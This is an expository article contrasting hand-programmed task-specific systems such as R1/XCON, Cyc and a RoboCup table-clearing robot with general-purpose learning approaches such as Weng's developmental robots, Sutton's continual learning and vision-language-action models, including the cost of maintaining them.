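# Task-specific programming versus autonomous general-purpose learning in building intelligent machines

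## Two ways of building a machine that does a job

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do things people need intelligence for, such as recognising objects, planning a trip or holding a conversation. Engineers have taken two broad approaches. In task-specific programming, they study a job until they understand it, then write a program for it with rules for the situations they expect. In general-purpose learning, they write a program that isn't designed for any particular job and learns jobs from examples or practice. Most working machines use some of both. Researchers have argued for decades about whether task-specific programming limits what machines can become and how much a learner can do without help.

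In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (2001), Weng, McClelland and colleagues divided the traditional method into four steps. The engineer starts with a task that the engineer understands but the machine does not, designs a representation for it, writes a program that uses the representation, and runs the program. A representation is a fixed format in which the program describes the world. For a dining table, it might be a list of dishes and their positions. Juyang Weng, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, wanted to replace this method with a developmental program, which programmers write before anyone knows what the tasks will be.

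### A robot that clears a table

Engineers have tackled clearing a table both ways. In 2019 a team from the University of Texas at Austin prepared a robot for RoboCup@Home, a competition in which robots do chores in a mock apartment. One chore was to move plates and small spoons from a dining table into a dishwasher. *Solving Service Robot Tasks* (Shah, Jiang et al., 2019) describes the program the team wrote for it.

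The robot drives to the dining table and asks people to hand it the dishes. The team left out the step of picking them up because cutlery and plates are awkward to grip. The robot then drives to the dishwasher, whose location the team knew beforehand. The robot's estimate of its own position is only approximate, and one misplaced dish meant disqualification. So the program searches a map of nearby obstacles for the corner of the dishwasher, lines the robot up with that corner, and then puts the dish in the rack.

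Nearly every step here relies on something the team knew about the job. In another chore, storing groceries, the program finds the kitchen table by scanning for an edge at exactly the table's height, so somebody has to change that number if the kitchen gets a table of a different height. The team also changed the program when things went wrong. While the robot was taking out the garbage, the bag sometimes hung in front of its laser scanner, and the navigation software treated the bag as an obstacle and found no way forward. The team responded by having the robot hold the bag higher. A change like this, made after a failure to keep it from happening again, is a patch. It is hard to say how well the whole system worked, because customs held up the team's own robot, the replacement had faulty hardware, and the trials Shah and colleagues document are their most successful ones.

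The learning route begins with a neural network, in effect a very large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes those numbers a little at a time to bring the formula's outputs closer to the ones people want. The general name for this is machine learning, which Weng and colleagues define in much the same way, as data modifying a program's parameters while it runs. For a table-clearing robot, the inputs are camera images, the positions of the arms and an instruction in words, and the outputs are arm movements. Roboticists call such a network a vision-language-action model.

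Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Patches*, trained a model to move two bowls from a table into a draining basket with two robot arms, passing each bowl from one arm to the other on the way. They trained it to copy 100 demonstrations in which people steered the arms through the job by remote control. The model succeeded in only 20% of 30 trials. Models like this tend to manage the easy stretches of a job but fail in the short phases that need precision.

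The team used reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, to fix those phases. Richard Sutton, one of its leading figures, describes it in the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star* as a simplified version of how a person or an animal learns. The learner gets positive feedback for what works and negative feedback for what fails, and good behaviour builds up over time. In the bowl experiment, the feedback was one if the phase succeeded and zero if not. Jiang and colleagues trained a small helper network for each difficult phase, then trained the main model on the helpers' outputs and removed the helpers. The main model then cleared the table in all 30 trials.

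Nobody wrote a rule about bowls for the learned robot, but people did choose the job, steer the arms, step in during practice and mark which phases needed the extra training. Its perfect score isn't comparable with the performance of the 2019 robot, which had to find its way around an apartment and load a dishwasher. But the learned robot does its own gripping, which the Texas team skipped.

Robots have no source of demonstrations comparable to the internet's text. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes one solution, from a company called Tau. It sells inexpensive home cleaning by robots that its staff operate remotely, and in return it uses customers' homes to train the robots.

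A language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions or write programs. Many robot models, including *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), start from a related model that also takes in images. This is useful because clearing a table takes some general knowledge. The robot in *Hi Robot* (2025) has to treat reusable plastic cups as dishes and paper cups as trash, and when a user says "that's not trash", it puts back the bowl it had picked up. An agent is a system that repeatedly takes an action, registers the result and picks the next action. The table-clearing robot is an agent, and so is a language model that can operate a web browser.

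### Three questions that come apart

The choice between programming and learning involves at least three questions: whether people programmed the behaviour or the machine learned it, whether the system does one task or many, and whether people or the machine correct its errors. The answer to the first often doesn't predict the other two. A learned system may do only one task and depend on people to correct it, and a programmed system may do many tasks and need little repair.

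WeatherNext Cyclones, for example, is a Google DeepMind model that only predicts weather, and tropical cyclones in particular. It learned to do this from past weather data and a database of historical storms, and it does it very well. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that when Hurricane Isaias formed in the autumn of 2026, conventional models initially predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the outset that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

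So the system is learned and narrow, and people correct it. *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning* (Lapointe, 2026) reports that an early version predicted the paths of storms well but their strength badly. The developers noticed this, worked out what was missing and trained the model on an expert database of past cyclones. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) finds the same weakness in other weather models, which persistently underestimate how strong storms are, and people again devised the remedy.

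Automated planners are close to the reverse case. A planner is a hand-written program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It takes two files as input. The domain file lists the kinds of objects and the available actions, such as driving a truck between connected cities. The task file describes the starting situation and the goal, for example that a truck is in Paris with a package on board and the package should end up in London. Everything specific to trucks is in these files, so the same program can stack blocks or solve a puzzle about pushing crates when given different ones.

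Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran three such planners on 360 tasks from eight domains. The best planner solved 234 on one processor core. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, solved 245 but needed vastly more computing power. The planner handles many jobs without training, but its generality is limited because somebody has to write a domain file for each new kind of job and correct any errors in it. *R-LGP* (2023) put a planner on a real robot that cleared objects from a surface into a drawer. The planner took 17 seconds to work out the six-step sequence, but people had defined the steps, including taking hold of the knob.

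"Correcting an error" can mean two things. The Texas robot's wheels drift, so its gripper arrives slightly off target. Its hand-written program uses a camera in the hand to measure the gap and moves the robot until the gripper lines up, so the machine corrects its own error many times a day. But when the garbage bag blocked the laser, the fault was in the program, and the team had to rewrite it. The debate is about this second, deeper kind of error, where the machine's knowledge is wrong.

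Language models are learned and do many tasks, but their parameters usually stop changing once training ends, and their developers fix faults by training them further. Sutton is unimpressed with them for roughly this reason. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* quotes his call for agents that "learn continually", meaning that they keep learning while in use.

### Sutton's charge

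That call repeats a complaint Sutton (2001) made much earlier in a short note, *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*. He held that AI had neglected its essential objective, "the turning over of responsibility" for a system's decisions and organisation to the system itself. In his view, the field had come to applaud complex systems that worked well mainly because their designers had some insight into one particular problem. Sutton granted that this might be good engineering, but argued that for AI it also matters how a system was made, because one that relies too much on manual tuning cannot "scale past what can be held in the heads of a few programmers".

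Sutton illustrates what an intelligent machine would have to know with one that can recognise a bagel and move around, and that combines these abilities to get the bagel when it is hungry. Such knowledge is valuable because the machine can use it in ways nobody planned. There will be a lot of it, and some of it will be wrong. Sutton asked, "Who is responsible for maintaining correctness, people or the machine?" Sutton thought everyone would like the machine to do it, but it was hard to see how, so people went on making the repairs themselves. Three days later, in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), Sutton identified the missing requirement, which is that an AI must be able to tell for itself whether it is working correctly.

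The first note gives an argument but no measurements. Its claim about a few programmers is too strong if taken literally, because large companies maintain programs far bigger than a few people could remember. Even so, if every new job brings new rules, some of those rules are wrong, and only people can find out which, then the human work grows along with the machine's knowledge.

Learning alone does not get around that. Jiang and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations for each of their longer tasks and also had to label the difficult phases, so their robot too needs more human effort for every job it takes on. A model that covers many jobs at once may reduce the effort per job, and Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, is counting on this. It trained one model on data from eight different robots doing tasks that ranged from bussing dishes to folding clothes, with the stated aim of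 giving it a general grasp of physical interaction. Even so, people still decide when such a model is wrong. Sutton's complaint is mostly about the third question above, who corrects the errors, and it can apply even to a thoroughly learned system.

### Two senses of responsibility

"Responsibility" has two senses here. One is maintenance, the job of noticing that a system is wrong and correcting it. The other is accountability, which means having to answer, morally or legally, for harm the system does. Sutton's note is about maintenance and doesn't propose that machines should bear the blame, though a reader from law or ethics could easily take it that way.

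Maintaining a forecasting model is different from being accountable for its errors. In 2023, physics-based models failed to predict that Hurricane Otis would grow from a tropical storm into a Category 5 hurricane, and it killed dozens of people on Mexico's Pacific coast. Even if a model could repair itself overnight to predict the next such storm, the same people would still be accountable for explaining to the public why the forecast missed this one.

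In any workplace, an employee may likewise check and redo their own work without the boss looking at it, but the firm still has to answer to the customer. The US National Hurricane Center has used DeepMind's model in its official forecasts since 2025, but the forecasts remain the center's own. The headline of eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) sums up the arrangement. A machine can therefore take over some or all of the maintenance without relieving anyone of accountability.

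Sutton's opponents have three main replies. The first is that learners depend on knowledge their designers build in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave this reply to Sutton's later "bitter lesson", the thesis that general methods backed by growing computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge. The second is that engineered systems work today, often with little computing power. One planner, for example, needs only one processor core. The third is that the more people hand over to a machine, the harder it gets to say who should answer for what it does. In the worst case there is a responsibility gap, where the machine has caused harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

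## Specifying a task in code and patching its failures

Sutton argues that people can't keep up with the repairs once a program contains enough knowledge. Expert systems, which companies began building in the 1980s, provide a rough test of this claim. These programs apply a large stock of specialist knowledge to a narrow job. One of the best documented, R1, configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, an American manufacturer. It began at Carnegie Mellon University, and Digital later renamed it XCON.

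Digital let customers pick their own components, so most orders were unique. Some left out a part the machine needed, and others combined parts that wouldn't work together. Employees called technical editors had to find these problems and draw up assembly instructions. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that, before R1, three attempts to automate this work with standard programming methods had failed.

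### How R1 grew

John McDermott, the computer scientist who built R1, followed a cycle familiar to most programmers, which starts with understanding the task. He recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981) that he spent several days at Digital with an engineer who had already broken the job into subtasks, and then had two thick manuals to work through at home.

McDermott then represented each component as a list of attributes and values, and had R1 keep a running description of the order and the partly assembled machine. He also wrote rules, each with conditions and actions. For example, if R1 is placing circuit boards of a certain kind, enough slots are free in the right place, and certain other conditions hold, a rule specifies what to do next. R1 compares its rules with the current description, picks one whose conditions hold, carries out its actions and starts again, typically about a thousand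 times per order. If two rules fit and one is a more specific version of the other, R1 uses the more specific one. This makes exceptions easy to add, because the programmer can leave the old rule alone and write a new one with an extra condition.

The first version had about 250 rules, took about three months of one person's work and could handle simple orders. McDermott then ran it on harder orders and showed the results to Digital's experts. When an expert found a mistake, he and the expert worked out which situations caused it and what R1 should have done instead. McDermott wrote a rule to fix the mistake, and usually several more for related cases the expert had thought of during the discussion, before running more orders.

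In the spring of 1979 McDermott guessed that R1 had about half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September it had about 750 rules, three times as many as before, so the special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Better planning might not have helped much, because McDermott found that experts could apparently say what was missing only when they saw the program make a mistake. Failures are therefore part of how developers collect knowledge with this method.

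Digital tested R1 that autumn on 50 recent orders. Six experts checked the output, spending eight hours on the first order, and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. After each batch of ten, McDermott and a Digital engineer made corrections and reran the faulty orders.

R1 performed worse in regular use than people had hoped. From May to December 1980, Digital's factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly a fifth of the reports were misunderstandings, and another fifth came from errors in the input. The rest, covering about a quarter of all orders, came from faults in R1's rules or parts database. McDermott attributed this to R1 having so far processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place.

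One complaint was about the specification itself, which required R1 to add missing parts to incomplete orders. This had been one of the main reasons for building R1, but the factories didn't want the parts added. They assembled what they could while somebody asked the customer about the rest, so they couldn't use R1's diagrams for the roughly one order in five that was incomplete. The team made R1 configure these orders a second time without the added parts, which took about 50 new rules.

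### Why the next patch can cost more

A patch can break rules that already worked, so the programmer should check it against them. A program with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rules that could interact, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 rules and about 50 million for 10,000. Adding one rule creates 100 new pairs in the smaller program and 10,000 in the larger one, so the larger program has a hundred times as many new interactions to check, though the patch may be equally short in both.

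A rule from the later XCON shows how rules can interact. *Configuring the Computer System*, a University of Auckland course text, prints it in English. The rule determines whether a certain disk drive can go into a cabinet, and it has 14 conditions. One is that no cabinet of another type has unused disk space, which ensures that those cabinets fill up first. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on the rules that fill those cabinets, and a programmer who changes one of them could stop this rule from working without editing it.

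Fifty million is an upper bound on the pairs that matter, though, and a well-organised program has far fewer. The first condition of the disk rule restricts it to the step in which XCON mounts parts in containers, so rules for other steps can't compete with it. Suppose programmers divide 10,000 rules into 100 groups of 100, and no rule affects another group. That leaves 100 × 4,950 = 495,000 pairs, about 1% of the total. As long as the groups stay that size, the work needed for each patch also stops growing. Real groups are less isolated, because each step has to work with the partly built machine left by the previous one. Counting pairs also misses interactions that occur only when three rules are combined. So the arithmetic explains how upkeep could become unmanageable, but whether it does depends on how people organise the program.

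R1's early history has evidence for both. McDermott's team added the second pass for incomplete orders, and a way of handling large customers' special requirements, with virtually no change to the existing rules. But the patches of 1979 had left the program messy. When McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in early 1980, it shrank from about 750 rules to 500 even though it gained some abilities. Part of the reduction came from a better programming language, but they cut about 150 rules because those were redundant or could be replaced by a general rule or a simpler strategy. The rewrite took about four person-months, more than the first version had.

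### Rules for chess positions

Sutton gives chess as an example of patching gone wrong. Many early chess programs contained advice about what kind of move to make in each kind of position. There were a great many kinds of position, and as programmers added more advice, the rules interacted in unexpected ways. The programs became brittle, failing easily in situations their programmers hadn't anticipated, and needed constant maintenance. They soon lost out to programs that searched huge numbers of possible moves and replies.

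Sutton doesn't name any of these programs or say how many rules they had, so his account is weaker evidence than Digital's records. People also wrote the search programs, so their success doesn't show that learning beats programming. Even Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess machine, scored positions with a formula that people had tuned by hand. The losing programs stored an answer for each kind of situation, while the winning ones worked out the answer from the rules of the game, much as the planners described earlier work out a delivery route. So programmers can sometimes escape the patch cycle by writing a more general program, but chess makes this unusually easy because its rules are few and never change.

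### XCON at ten thousand rules

Digital's rules did change, and the company set up its own group to maintain XCON. In *R1 And Beyond*, Stephen Polit, who worked at Digital, writes that the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. To avoid the same trouble with later systems, Digital started training its maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

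Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change. By then the number of possible pairs of rules had grown far faster than the number of rules.

| Date | Rules | Possible pairs | Source for the rules |
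|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | 31,000 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | 281,000 | McDermott |
| Mid-1980, after the rewrite | 500 | 125,000 | McDermott |
| 1984 | 2,500 | 3.1 million | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | 6.1 million | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19 million | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | 51 million | University of Auckland |

Some of these changes were updates for new products rather than repairs. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) cite Digital's estimate that 40–50% of its product knowledge changed each year. At AT&T, where they worked, some telephone equipment changed almost as fast. A configurator that had learned from examples would also have needed updating for new products.

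Bobrow and colleagues break down 2,500 of the rules that Digital added to XCON. Slightly under 40% made major refinements to what the program already did, and another 10% made minor ones. About 35% covered new types of computer, and about 15% extended the job to things like cable and floor layouts. So only about half of the growth looks like patching, and the rest came from people asking XCON to do more.

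Digital's remedy was RIME, a new rule language for XCON's successor. *RIME* (Bachant, 1988) presents the language as a programming methodology that helps people design and develop an expert system. Wright and colleagues add that Digital found ways to divide the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise, since the products had become too complex for any one person to keep up with. This applies the grouping from the calculation above to a real program. How much work it saved is unclear, but people still had to find and fix the errors.

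Bobrow and colleagues still judged XCON's high maintenance costs well worth paying, partly because customers paid only once their machines were working, so a missing part could delay payment. By 1986 XCON was configuring more than 97% of orders for VAX-11 computers, the family it was originally built for. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes, gives a total of 80,000 orders by 1986 and savings of $25 million a year, while the Auckland text cites Digital's own figure of about $40 million.

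These savings are rough estimates, but they far exceed the cost of development. Developing R1 into XCON had taken a little over 50 person-years by 1986. Even at $200,000 per person-year, a high figure for the time, the work would have cost about $10 million, less than half of one year's savings at the lower estimate.

### Programming a robot for what can go wrong

XCON worked with descriptions of parts, whereas a robot has to handle the parts themselves. In *Error management for robot programming*, Smith and Gini (1992) show a program of six short statements that makes an industrial arm pick up a part, lift it and put it back. On a real factory floor the part may slip, jam or be missing, so engineers usually add sensor checks and a recovery procedure for each kind of failure they can anticipate. Smith and Gini report a common belief among robotics engineers that less than 20% of the code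 describes the robot's task, while the rest is there to detect errors and prevent disasters.

That would mean at least four lines about errors for every line about the task, but the figure is engineers' folklore that Smith and Gini took from a 1987 paper, not a measurement. There are firmer reasons to expect a lot of error code. One sensor reading can have several causes, and an error may show up long after its cause. Engineers typically work out the recovery procedures by trial and error for one robot in one setting, and a minor change to either can force major changes to the program. Smith and Gini also cite a proof that the problem of automatically generating a complete set of procedures in advance is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it in every case.

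Smith and Gini's alternative was to write the error handling once and use it for many tasks. The engineer supplies the short task program and a list of the objects and positions in the robot's work area. Their software works out what should be true after each step, for example that the gripper is holding the part after closing on it. If the sensor readings don't match, a separate program analyses what probably happened and plans a recovery, which might include fetching a part the engineer has listed as a spare. The system can't handle every error, and people still have to describe the work area. But an engineer with a new task no longer has to think of every mishap again, so here too the effort of patching depends a good deal on how people write the software.

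### Cyc and common sense

In 1984 the American AI researcher Doug Lenat started Cyc, a much broader project to write down common sense in a form that a computer could reason with. Lenat (1995) gives as examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. When that paper was published, Cyc held about a million such statements, most of them too obvious for any encyclopedia to include.

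Lenat planned for people to enter knowledge by hand only until Cyc had enough to start learning more by reading and running its own experiments, according to a summary by the writer Yuxi Liu that Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*. Liu says Lenat repeatedly predicted that this breakthrough was close, but it never came. In *Cyc*, Liu puts the project's totals at 40 years, 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years of labour and $200 million.

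Dividing these figures gives 15,000 rules per person-year, or about 60 per working day, at less than $7 each. Writing knowledge down was therefore quite cheap, but the results were disappointing. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for practical use after 31 years. Liu concludes that Cyc never reached intellectual maturity and still shows no evidence of general intelligence. Liu also complains about the company's secrecy, which makes that conclusion hard for outsiders to check.

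Cyc's defenders mostly defend the attempt. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls it "a magnificent experiment" but admits he never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, doesn't expect Cyc to replace language models but argues that somebody still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, when Marcus thought they lacked common sense.

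Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) offer a stronger defence in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, which grew out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers. They want a new, open collection of knowledge that people can examine and verify. In their view, restricted access to Cyc kept a wider community from forming around it, and robotics teams now build the everyday knowledge they need from scratch for each project. They also point out that a language model's knowledge is mostly implicit, so it is hard to guarantee how and when the model will use it.

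In 1995, Lenat asked how far a simpler system without Cyc's common sense could get, and he expected experience to settle the question. Chaudhri and colleagues consider it still open. But they grant that language models do very well on tasks that need knowledge of the world, and that neural networks have driven much of the progress on jobs Lenat had in mind for Cyc, such as translation and understanding speech. None of this required people to write common-sense rules by hand. Hand-written knowledge has clearly fallen behind as a route to broad common sense, though it may still be useful as a check.

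### Reading, testing and proving a program

Written code lets people check whether a task has been specified correctly, which is a serious argument for written code in general. Wright and colleagues built a configurator called PROSE for AT&T's telephone equipment. In one type of shelf, two kinds of circuit board share seven slots, and a rule limits the number of one kind to seven minus the number of the other. Anyone who knows the product can read that rule and say whether it is right. AT&T's product experts did this in regular inspections and often cleared up the programmers' misunderstandings. The software also flagged many contradictions between rules.

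Programmers can test code by rerunning old cases after every change, as McDermott did with the faulty orders. Tests cover only the cases somebody tries, but a proof can sometimes cover every possible case. If a program accepts an order only when the number of boards of the first kind is at most seven minus the number of the second kind, then no accepted order can contain more than seven boards of the two kinds combined. Researchers have also proved properties of much larger programs. They have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires, and that the compiler CompCert preserves the meaning of the programs it translates.

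A proof like this shows that the program matches its specification, but the specification can still be wrong. R1 did exactly what its designers intended when it added missing parts, so it would have passed such a proof even while the factories were complaining. Somebody could also read and understand each of XCON's 10,129 rules and still not know what they would do together. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies* points out that the outcome in rule-based configurators depends on the order of the rules, and that facts about the product are mixed with instructions for solving the problem. Later configurators keep these facts separate, and AT&T's engineers said their own version of this separation made maintenance much easier.

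These advantages matter most when people already know the right rules and mistakes have serious consequences. Chaudhri and colleagues give the example of income tax, where the law supplies the rules and an approximate answer isn't good enough. They also mention arithmetic, which chatbots used to do poorly. Language models can now run a calculator instead, but somebody had to specify that program too. Most of the world's software is still specified this way, from payroll systems to web browsers, even when a language model writes some of the code. Maintenance is a normal part of its cost. In the 1980s, ordinary business software already took about as much effort to maintain as to develop, so XCON's upkeep was less unusual than it may seem.

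### Where the method stops paying

These cases look more like a limit on the method's breadth than a failure of the method. XCON had a catalogue of parts, experts who could tell a good configuration from a bad one, and tens of thousands of orders to spread the cost of each rule over. Under those conditions, Digital kept a program of thousands of rules useful for years while half of it changed annually, although the company had to hire and train more people to manage it.

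Knowledge coded for one task is hard to use for another. Bobrow and colleagues give the example of a payroll program, which contains a good deal of knowledge about tax. An employee might want to ask it how two more deductions would change the tax due, but a conventional payroll program can't answer until a programmer recodes it. Somebody has to foresee each new use and pay for the programming. Cyc was an attempt to avoid this by storing knowledge without deciding in advance what it was for. But it had no equivalent of Digital's customers, whose orders would show week after week which rules were wrong. One secretive project can't prove that broad hand-written knowledge is impossible, but Cyc was a serious attempt that took 2,000 person-years.

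Household robots run into this limit as well. The Texas team's fix for the hanging garbage bag took little work, but it helps with only one chore, and homes differ much more than Digital's computers did. McDermott didn't consider patching an ideal way to build such programs either. It produced convoluted rules, which McDermott attributed to "our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn".

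## Programs written before the task is known

When McDermott wrote that, the idea of a program that learns its job was already three decades old. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing estimated how long it would take to write, by hand, a program that could pass for a person in conversation. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, about sixty people would need fifty years if none of their work was wasted. This is 3,000 person-years, 50% more than people later put into Cyc. Turing remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind, which he hoped would be much simpler, and then educating it.

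Turing had already sketched how such an education might work. Proudfoot (2017) describes his "P-type" machine, which begins with an incomplete program and fills the gaps with tentative instructions. The teacher uses a "pain" signal to cancel these instructions or a "pleasure" signal to make them permanent, and so only has to judge the machine's behaviour, not edit its program. Sammut (2013) mentions a similar early program, BOXES, which learned by trial and error to balance a pole on a moving cart.

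Nils Nilsson, one of the first generation of AI researchers, took up the idea in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). His "employment test", quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, requires a machine to do the jobs that people ordinarily do and measures progress by the fraction it can do. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as harder than one in which a robot has to earn a university degree. Nilsson wanted engineers to pass the employment test with a general-purpose, "educable" system rather than a separate system for each job. The system would have minimal though still extensive built-in abilities, and people could then teach it any job.

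Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, picked dishwasher, paralegal, security guard, marriage counsellor and others as examples of such jobs from a list of more than 1,500. If each program took 50 person-years to write, as XCON did, 1,500 programs would take about 75,000 person-years. The largest software companies employ more people than that, so the total is feasible. But XCON took over only part of one job at one company, and it is hard to imagine writing rules for counselling a couple.

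### Leaving the task out

Weng and colleagues turned the child machine into a method for building robots. The engineer starts with a body suited to the robot's environment, such as land or water, rather than with a task, as a traditional engineer would. The engineer then writes the developmental program, the robot starts running it at "birth", and people raise the robot by interacting with it in real time.

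Weng and Zhang, in *Developmental Robots*, express the difference in two formulas. In the traditional method, the machine is A = H(E, T), where H stands for the human developer, E for the conditions in which the machine will operate and T for the task. In the developmental method, the newborn machine is A(0) = H(E). This formula has no T, and the robot meets its tasks only after time zero, through its sensors. From then on, its teachers have no access to its internal representation, so they can't add rules or patches and must correct its mistakes by teaching it.

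Weng and colleagues list five properties that set a developmental program apart. It isn't specific to a task, and its programmers don't know what the tasks will be. It generates its own representation of an unknown task. It learns "online", meaning while it acts, as animals do. Its learning is also open-ended, so skills it learns early support later ones. For example, a robot has to learn to hold a pen before it can learn to write.

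Weng and colleagues based part of their case for such a general program on neuroscience. In one experiment, researchers connected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the brain pathway that normally serves hearing. The hearing region gradually developed a representation like the one normally found in the visual region, and the animals learned to do visual tasks with it. Weng and colleagues concluded that the same principles of development work for both senses.

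They also expected a developmental program to be easier to write than a task-specific one. The brightness of a single point in a camera image depends on the lighting, the object's shape and surface, the viewing angle and the camera. A programmer who writes rules for recognising objects has to understand all of this. A developmental program only needs a way to pick up statistical regularities from images, which could be much simpler than the world that produces them.

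### What SAIL learned

Weng's laboratory tested this on SAIL, a human-sized robot on wheels with one arm, two cameras, a microphone and touch sensors. A person taught it to get around a university building by pushing it along the corridors. Force sensors detected the push, the wheels moved in response, and the program linked each camera image to the robot's direction of travel. After four trips, the teacher began pushing only where SAIL still needed help. SAIL could navigate the corridors using only its cameras after about ten trips.

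The program stores the images it has seen in a tree. Each branching point sorts them by features that matter for the action and disregards others, such as the lighting. A new image passes down the tree to the most similar stored ones, and the robot does what it learned to do for those images. This search is fast. If every branching point split the stored images in half, the program could search a million of them in about 20 steps. SAIL updated both its steering and its tree about ten times a second.

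SAIL, the robot, learned spoken commands with the same tree-building method. A trainer said a command and then pressed a touch sensor linked to the right motor. Later the trainer used a "good" and a "bad" button, much like Turing's pleasure and pain signals. After 15 to 30 minutes with one trainer, SAIL followed about 90% of commands correctly. In a test of 15 commands, it looked in the right direction every time but closed its hand only eight of the ten times it was asked. It also learned to perform several gripper movements in sequence in response to one new command.

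Weng and Zhang didn't have to reprogram SAIL between these skills, which is good evidence that one program can acquire several unrelated tasks. But they had built in some reflexes, a coarse architecture, and the links between touch sensors and motors. Fifteen commands are also very few compared with XCON's thousands of rules, so the experiments don't show whether SAIL could have handled that much knowledge any better.

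### Clean and muddy tasks

By 2008, computers played excellent chess but were poor at seeing and at understanding speech. To explain this, Weng (2008) divided tasks into clean and muddy ones in *Task Muddiness, Intelligence Metrics, and the Necessity of Autonomous Mental Development*. He listed 26 factors that make a task muddy, in five groups: the surroundings, the input, what goes on inside the machine, the output and the goal. Some of these factors apply to chess and to a household robot as follows.

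| Factor | Computer chess | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Symbols that people have prepared | Raw images and sound |
| Surroundings | Fixed and known | Changing, and different in every home |
| Representation | Supplied by the programmer | Left for the robot to form |
| Describing the goal | Easy in mathematics (checkmate) | Very hard in mathematics |
| Timing of the goal | Before people build the machine | Mostly afterwards |
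| Wording of the goal | Computer code | Everyday speech |

The goal causes the most trouble. If the goal is to obey the owner, the owner would have to give instructions every time the doorbell rings or a child steps onto the lawn while the robot is mowing, and Weng questions whether owners would want that.

Weng multiplies the factors to get a task's muddiness, m = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ, where each factor is at least 1. Ten factors of 2 give a muddiness of 1,024, while one factor of 20 and nine factors of 1 give only 20. A task is therefore very muddy only if it is muddy in several ways at once. Logarithms keep very large quantities manageable. A small greyscale image of 240 by 320 points has 256^76,800 possible values, a number whose base-2 logarithm is 614,400. For a chessboard, whose 64 squares are each empty or hold one of 12 kinds of piece, the logarithm is about 237.

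The formula illustrates Weng's view that designing representations by hand "quickly gets out of hand" as the muddiness multiplies, which is why he thought developmental programs were necessary. It doesn't prove it, since Weng advises against calculating actual scores.

Weng called visual recognition, speech recognition and translation muddy tasks, and he expected traditional systems to do them badly. Hand-written rules did lose out in all three. But the systems that now do them well are neural networks that people trained beforehand on large datasets, a method Weng also counted as traditional. So he was right about where hand-written rules would fail, but the systems that replaced them didn't have to develop the way a child does.

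### Whose intelligence is it?

In Weng's view, a traditional program and its programmer also carry out a task jointly. A word processor handles column widths and line spacing because a programmer understood these concepts and designed a representation for them. Weng credits the programmer with the intelligence when a traditional machine does a muddy task well, but credits the machine itself when it is developmental.

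Weng's claim fits R1, whose rules came from McDermott and Digital's experts. It fits Deep Blue less well, because the programmers couldn't have beaten the world chess champion themselves. Weng could reply that people did the intelligent part by turning chess into a search problem. The claim fits trained networks least well, because people choose a network's structure and training data, but nobody designs the representation it uses to translate a sentence.

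François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a different criterion in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it has met before. Skill at any one task is little evidence of this efficiency, because developers can produce that skill by writing in the knowledge or by supplying so much training data that hardly any situation is new. Either way, the system may do very well at the task and still be unable to handle an unfamiliar situation.

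The two criteria can rate the same system differently. Weng's depends on who made the representation, so a network that forms its own from a huge amount of data does fairly well. Chollet's also takes the amount of data into account. SAIL's ten walks along the corridors count in its favor by that standard, although its reflexes count against it. A large language model looks inefficient if one counts all its training text, but once trained it can often learn a new task from a handful of examples.

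Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, drew a related distinction between what a system can do and what it can learn to do. Once testers settle on a fixed set of problems, somebody can build a system that solves only those. Wang therefore wanted to measure how much a system's abilities change over time.

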